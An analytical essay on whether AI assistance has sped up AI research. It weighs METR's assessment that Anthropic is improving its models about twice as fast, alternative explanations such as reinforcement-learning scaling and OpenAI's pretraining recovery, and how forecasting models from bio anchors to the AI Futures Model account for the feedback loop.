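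Later evidence suggests that Greenblatt's guess was too low, at least for the autumn. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Overall, AI seems to have sped up progress by a factor of around 2 in mid-2026, though anything from 1.5 to 3 is hard to rule out. Anthropic could narrow that range by having engineers judge how much each change in a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 contributed to the research.

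### What people still do

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude matches or beats skilled people at running well-specified experiments but does much worse at choosing goals.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which people chose a research problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude agents did nearly everything else. The problem was whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. Their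 method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

People also have to check the work. Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, and the company now has Claude review every change before it merges. In a test on past incidents, that review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than they can follow up, so the ability to tell the good from the bad has become scarcer.

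Claude's research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had made a poor choice and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time, so a model that made all such decisions would spoil many good choices as well as fix some mistakes.

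Anthropic argues that this may not hold research back much, because breakthroughs like the Transformer come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That describes a laboratory's daily work well, but a rare change can contribute more than all the work in between, as the switch to Transformers did in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

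## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

More research work matters to the loop only if it produces better models sooner. Researchers could get four times as much done and still improve their models at the old rate if improvements had become harder to find or they had to wait for chips to run experiments. Measuring this second link requires comparing how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before AI did much of the work. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5.

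### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try those models itself.

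*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team added that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the data using a newer rate of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

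The unreleased models matter a good deal to this result. Mowshowitz observes that with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise followed the old trend. The later internal models don't fit that pattern. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
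|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The 95% interval is narrower than it should be for most purposes because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Even that uncertainty can be large. For example, Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3 on the public index, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. That range spans about nine points, or about seven months of progress at Anthropic's old pace.

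The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across test questions. The larger the gap in difficulty between the hardest questions and the rest, the more a model has improved when it starts to solve them. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks, because fewer questions are left to tell the best models apart.

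METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so putting them all on one scale distorts the comparison. The result also depends on the starting period, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025 and a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

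Some increase seems likely, since even the least favourable analysis gives a figure above 1. The effect on a timeline would range from very small at 1.1 to large at 1.9.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

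Anyone can argue with the AECI trend, and dprkay and others have redrawn it with different lines. But METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause are mostly redacted, so outsiders have to take that judgement largely on trust. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

There are some reasons to trust METR's work. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed facts that it could have left out. It reported that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Less reassuringly, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, and did so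 before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The agreement is some evidence that the estimates are accurate, though both organisations relied on Anthropic's records.

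The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold near it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when capabilities progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly connected with AI automation. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Cotra may be right, but METR's estimate doesn't establish it, because if the period from March 2024 to October 2025 was slow for Anthropic, doubling that pace is less than doubling its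 fastest one.

### METR's guess of 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI supplies 0.72 of the added 0.9, and the pace would be 1.18 times the old one without the additional AI help.

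The guess is about the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the trend first turned upwards in late 2025. It claims that AI has since become the main reason progress stays fast, but its arguments for this are among those redacted.

In the interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. In October, AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could automate it, and this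 looks like such a case.

METR also looked for obstacles that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It found no obvious ones (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

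The first step is to separate progress in algorithms from growth in training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, and METR is confident that training compute has not been growing faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress and training compute supplies one third, then to double the rate of progress while compute's part stays the same, algorithms have to supply five thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times their old contribution. If they normally supply half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

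The second step separates labour from experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5. With experiment compute on its old path, the labour uplift must then be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a range of 4 to 9. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the range would be about 3.5 to 7.4.

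Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table repeats these two steps for several of METR's figures, on the assumption that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms account for two thirds of ordinary progress.

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's part of the acceleration only | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
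| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 11.6 |

Cotra's third step allows for easy ideas running out sooner. A company that improves its algorithms twice as fast also reaches the harder ideas twice as fast. Hiring and growth in compute used to be enough to keep up with the rising difficulty. Hiring hasn't sped up much, so AI has to provide a growing uplift just to hold the new pace. Suppose research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. At twice that rate, it has to grow ninefold a year. After six months, the company needs 3 times its original effort instead of 1.7 times. AI has to make up the difference, and because effort rises only with the square root of labour, the uplift has to triple, say from 4 to 12.

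Cotra estimates that the uplift from AI today is equivalent to each researcher working about ten times as fast, but calls the estimate very uncertain.

The figure is close to what Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. But they voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI helped them at all. The 45-fold rise in code per engineer is no better as a check, because it is consistent with an uplift anywhere from under 4 to over 12.

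Cotra's most doubtful assumption is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it were 0.5 and experiment compute stayed on its previous trend, extra labour could never quite double the pace of algorithmic progress, so no uplift would be large enough to explain METR's estimate. The estimate therefore implies that either labour and compute substitute for each other fairly easily or Anthropic has also put more compute into experiments.

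### Credit for the chips

Tadepalli argues for the second possibility. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments or shift it from other uses.

In the simplest version of Tadepalli's model, the company increases experiment compute by the same factor as labour. The exponents in Greenblatt's rule are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so Tadepalli divides METR's 80% in that proportion, attributing 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to compute. The remaining 20% still has other causes.

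This version assumes that the unit price of computing power stays the same however much the company buys, which is probably false. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share returns to 80% if the price rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. If labour and compute are also hard to substitute for each other, the share stays below 75% even when the price rises fourfold. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the work was now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that labour and compute are hard to substitute.

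Tadepalli's argument also changes Cotra's conversion. If experiment compute grows in step with labour, doubling both doubles algorithmic progress. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require only 2 to 3 times the labour, rather than the square of that, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is much nearer to Kwa's summer estimate of 2.5 than to the staff's 12.

How much of this counts as the loop depends on the forecast. Anthropic had reason to run the extra experiments only because AI had made them easy to set up, so in one sense METR was right to credit AI with their results. Giving AI that credit is good enough for predicting the next year, if Anthropic can keep getting chips, but not for predicting what would happen with a fixed supply, where only the part due to labour would remain.

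### Reinforcement learning, or one very large model

Other explanations of the upturn at Anthropic don't require a feedback loop. The most serious comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), which points to an earlier acceleration. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it.

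The 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year, but it did in late 2025, by about the same amount. Each company's pace seems to have doubled once, at different times, rather than the whole industry's pace doubling twice. nostalgebraist asks why the second upturn shouldn't have the same cause as the first, with Anthropic simply scaling up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

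This explanation fits the timing and would also explain why METR finds a smaller acceleration when it includes every developer. It is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or use it better, without increasing the total any faster. METR accepts that something other than AI probably helped to start the acceleration. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept it going, but METR's evidence on this is redacted and nostalgebraist has only a few noisy scores. Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant from here if nostalgebraist is right, as OpenAI's did after 2024, and should keep rising if the loop is becoming the main driver.

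A second possibility is that one unusually large model produced most of the gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in scores with Mythos Preview and cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new class, larger than Anthropic's previous models. If so, progress might return to a slower pace with later models.

dprkay tested this by drawing separate lines through METR's data. They fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. So a single large model can explain part of the 1.9, but not all of it. dprkay also notices that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the new trend rests on fewer independent observations than it appears to.

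Tuning to benchmarks is harder to assess. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal tests than for the ones Epoch AI runs, which would inflate AECI. But METR thinks Anthropic's models may be less tuned than other companies' models. A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the slope, so tuning could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic started doing more of it in late 2025.

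Growth across the industry can also speed up when no individual company's growth does. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Similarly, the top score on a capability index rises faster once a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic only with its own past.

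### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

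These figures are logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, the perplexity of OpenAI's models was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. At those rates, nine months of 2026 brought a larger improvement than the previous four years. This reverses the usual pattern, in which each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last.

The sevenfold speedup looks less dramatic when the individual models are compared. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The speedup is therefore measured against a period in which pretraining had nearly stalled, and almost any recovery would be several times as fast.

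gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a recovery is all that happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026, just when the trend turns, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained larger models with computing power that it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

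For now, two years of saved-up ideas seem to explain the fall in loss better than the loop does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to help bring a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027, which suggests that the company doesn't think the main burst has come yet. If the fall continued well into 2027, after the saved-up ideas had run out, it would be stronger evidence for the loop.

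The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into chunks when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer chunks are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the earlier slope look too flat. The change can't explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards.

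Even a correct measure of loss would be a poor guide to overall capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, gives the same reason for not relying on loss alone.

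In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with OpenAI's loss breaking sharply from its trend while ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long output. Models write out their reasoning on most capability tests, whereas loss depends only on how well they predict the next chunk of text. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls has not produced anything close to a sevenfold change in how fast capability rises.

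### Google DeepMind and the public record

If AI assistance were enough to double the pace of progress, other companies that use it heavily should be speeding up too. However, Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

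A month later the company's emphasis had changed. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements can both be true if AI is responsible for many of the improvements but each one has become harder to find, so overall progress is no faster than before. However, both are the company's statements about itself, and no outside group has examined Google DeepMind as METR examined Anthropic.

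Anyone can check public records of discoveries. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) uses them to test whether language models have raised the rate of reported discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But these counts also rise when more people go looking, and finding theorems or software flaws faster does not by itself make the next model better. METR's April note on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, bears more directly on whether AI is helping to build better AI. Every entry is an improvement in training, so METR could sort the contributions into those made by people and those made by AI agents. The contest covers only small models, though, and the gains that matter most at Anthropic or Google may appear only in large ones.

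## How many years do forecasting models take off for the loop?

A modeller could measure how much the loop shortens a forecast by running the same model twice with the same inputs, once with AI systems helping the research and once without. Published forecasts rarely include both runs. Most give one date that accounts for the loop, and some leave the loop out, so readers have to estimate its effect by comparing forecasts that also differ in other ways.

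### From a fixed trend to gradual automation

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model does not include the loop. Its inputs are the computation needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of chips, and how much companies are willing to spend. It estimates the chance that someone can afford the training run by a given year. Epoch AI explains that Cotra assigned a 10% probability to the possibility that every comparison with biology had put the requirement far too low. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the model's median forecast was 2050.

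In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a fixed rate no matter who does the research. The loop therefore doesn't make the forecast date any earlier, except through AI help already reflected in the past trend, and there was hardly any such help in 2020.

The date now looks much too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, not because the loop was missing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by Scott Alexander, finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of a single image-recognition network. A 14-fold gain in efficiency takes ten years at 30% a year, but less than two and a half at 200%. Most of that error built up before AI systems could do much research.

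Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 added the loop. It bases the training requirement on the same kind of comparison with the brain, and splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. Davidson estimated how much effective compute an AI would need to do 20% of those tasks, and how much more to do all of them. Between those two points, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, which adds to research effort. More research effort makes software more efficient, according to an equation like Jones's, and this raises effective compute again.

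With Davidson's inputs, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. GATE, a similar later model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs. The loop may not account for the ten years between Cotra's date and Davidson's, because the milestones differ and Davidson chose his inputs three years later. The AI Futures Project's comparison gives dates only with automation switched on, so it doesn't isolate the loop's effect. It also reports that Davidson's model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with up-to-date figures for computing and algorithms. Correcting these ordinary inputs therefore moved the date by about as much as the gap between Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts.

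The gap between 20% and 100% automation still matters for the loop because it determines how long partial automation lasts before the milestone. If the gap is a factor of 1,000 in effective compute, and effective compute grows elevenfold a year, crossing it takes nearly three years without any speed-up, and AI help can bring the date forward during most of that time. If the gap is a factor of 10, there is less than a year for AI help to do so.

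### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence within a single year. Separate models supported the dates for the first milestone and for the takeoff that followed.

The main timelines model predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that would help a company as much as making all its programmers as good as its best one, speeding each up 30 times, and adding 30 copies of each. The model extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete until the length seemed sufficient for a superhuman coder. It represented AI help as a multiplier on research speed, and this multiplier rose from its estimated 2025 level to a much higher one when the superhuman coder arrived.

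With median inputs, the model gave January 2027 if each doubling of task length took less time than the last, and September 2028 if the doublings all took the same time. Both versions include the loop, so the 20-month difference comes from an assumption about the trend's shape that is unrelated to AI doing research.

The takeoff model came closer to a comparison with and without the loop. The forecasters estimated how long the existing human staff would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. Suppose people alone would need four years, and AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start and 20 times as fast by the end. If the speed-up grows smoothly in between, the step takes about five months. The loop removes more than three and a half years in this example, but the accuracy of that figure depends on guesses about how long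 a purely human effort would take, which will never be tested, and how much AI systems that don't exist yet would speed up research.

### What two years of loop looked like

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, it found that its old timelines model had made the loop too strong. The old model implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research in that model, progress would stay twice as fast, and eight years of progress would take four.

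In Jones's equation, by contrast, permanently doubling research effort with AI gains the company only about nine months of ordinary progress. This assumes that efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold a year and *r* is 1. Efficiency moves ahead of its old path, but researchers also reach the harder ideas sooner, so the lead levels off at one extra doubling, however long the help continues. The company gains more only if the AI help keeps growing.

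The old model also overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrives. A bug in how it filled in the years between 2025 and that milestone caused about half of the overstatement, and a more optimistic method of filling them in caused the rest.

With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the new model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The table gives the project's breakdown.

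| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | about 2 years later |
| New estimates of the task-length trend and other inputs | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input | about 1 year later |

The two years in the top row are one of the few published figures for how much the loop changes a forecast date. They are the difference between a strong loop and a weaker one, so the full effect in the old model must have been larger. Part of the last row arguably counts as an effect of the loop too, since AI researchers add less when they have to share a limited supply of chips.

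### The AI Futures Model

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding. The inputs are forecasts of computing power and staff, and the task-length trend, which sets how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. The stage ends at the automated coder (AC) milestone, when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

The second stage adds research taste, which helps a company get more out of each experiment, whereas automated coding helps it set up experiments faster. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third stage covers the takeoff to superintelligence.

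AI help enters all three stages through the same formulas, so it can make the automated coder arrive sooner as well as speed up what comes after. The effect on takeoff is smaller than in *AI 2027*, where each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of Lifland's simulations. The project didn't give a date for the whole model without AI help.

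Here too, the assumed trend matters as much as the loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, preferred a trend in which the doublings of task length speed up by themselves. With steady doublings and the same other inputs, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. But steady doublings every four months, the faster pace since 2024, gave 2030.

### METR's eight-parameter model

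METR's Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that one of them, which controls how much the doublings speed up, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a much smaller model with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. Its main equation is another version of Jones's:

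growth rate of *S* = constant × (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ ÷ *S*^β

Here *S* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and computing power matter, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

The model represents AI's help as *f*, the share of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of them, each remaining task gets twice as many people. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa took *f* to be between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a labour uplift of 1.33 to 2.

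The median simulation in Kwa's model passes 99% automation in 2032. Kwa deliberately made the model cautious. It has no separate term for research taste and doesn't use task lengths. Still, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

METR doesn't report a run of the model without AI help, but the equation is simple enough for a rough comparison. With the middle value of each of Kwa's ranges, the model reaches 99% automation in early 2033. If AI keeps improving but its contribution to research stays at the January 2026 level, the model gets there in late 2033. With these inputs, the loop shortens a wait of nearly eight years by only about nine months.

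The saving is small because Kwa gives labour little weight compared with computing power. By the time AI does 99% of the tasks, people work on the remaining 1%, and each of those tasks gets more than 60 times as many people as in January 2026. Because labour's weight, α, is about 0.21, this makes research only 2.4 times as fast.

Greenblatt's rule gives labour a weight of 0.55 out of 1, compared with about 0.24 in the middle of Kwa's range. Using 0.55 in the same equation gives late 2032 with the loop and autumn 2034 without it, a saving of about two years. The forecast with the loop hardly changes, which fits Kwa's finding that labour's weight has little effect on the date. But the weight strongly affects how many years the loop saves.

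### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its own forecasts in April, August and November 2026, each time towards earlier dates.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
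| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The main reasons for the April revision were unrelated to the loop. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that task lengths had been growing faster than they had assumed, so Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the bar for an automated coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. With steady four-month doublings, the lower bar alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

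At that point, AI help was behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing and staff.

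Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of research, the figure that matters most for the loop, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so by the end of that year it was helping only about as much as the scenario had assumed for the start of the year. The objection was a good one, because accurate predictions about data centres don't show that a scenario is right about the mechanism that drives its ending.

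In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and put the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

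This calculation has no separate term for the loop, because the five-month doubling time already includes any effect the loop has had so far. Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier, but the difference doesn't measure the loop's effect, because the overall forecast also draws on the full model and on other evidence. The August revision also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now allowed for the time needed to train a new AI system before anyone can use its improvements.

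### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its past pace. METR put the overall pace at 1.9 times that of the past and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is about 0.7 of the added 0.9.

Treating the growth as a multiplication gives nearly the same answer, 1.67 (1.9 to the power of 0.8). Dividing 1.9 by 1.18, the pace without the added AI help, gives about 1.6.

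The 80% matters more than the choice of formula. With Tadepalli's 44% instead, the speed-up would be only 1.4. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, notes that the project finds much less public evidence for the 1.7 than for the 1.9.

Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of those made in August, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. In the project's reconstruction of *AI 2027*, AI help reaches that level in about April 2027. This measure had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February, when the scenario seemed too fast, but it was now about five months ahead.

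Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had made their model too slow and reached no strong conclusion. The model gave METR's result less than a 4% chance, which is a good reason to consider both that the model may have been wrong and that METR's guess may be too high.

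### July or February

The November update extends several trends to the superhuman AI researcher, and compares them with the full model.

| Method | Median date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
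| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Trend in labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The straight-line projection for research taste assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace and that further automation adds nothing. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. The full model lets the help from AI keep growing and gives February 2027. That is five to seven months earlier, but the difference may not accurately measure the loop's effect.

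But the two calculations also start with AI at different levels of ability. To match METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. In those simulations, AI usually has better research taste in September 2026, about as good as a median human researcher's in the middle case. It therefore has less left to improve before the milestone and would get there sooner even if AI help stopped growing.

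Keeping only the runs that produce a rare result also tends to select for extreme values of every input. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because many of the runs they had kept before had unusually fast growth. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation is near, partly because AI is already better at research than he had realised, but as only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

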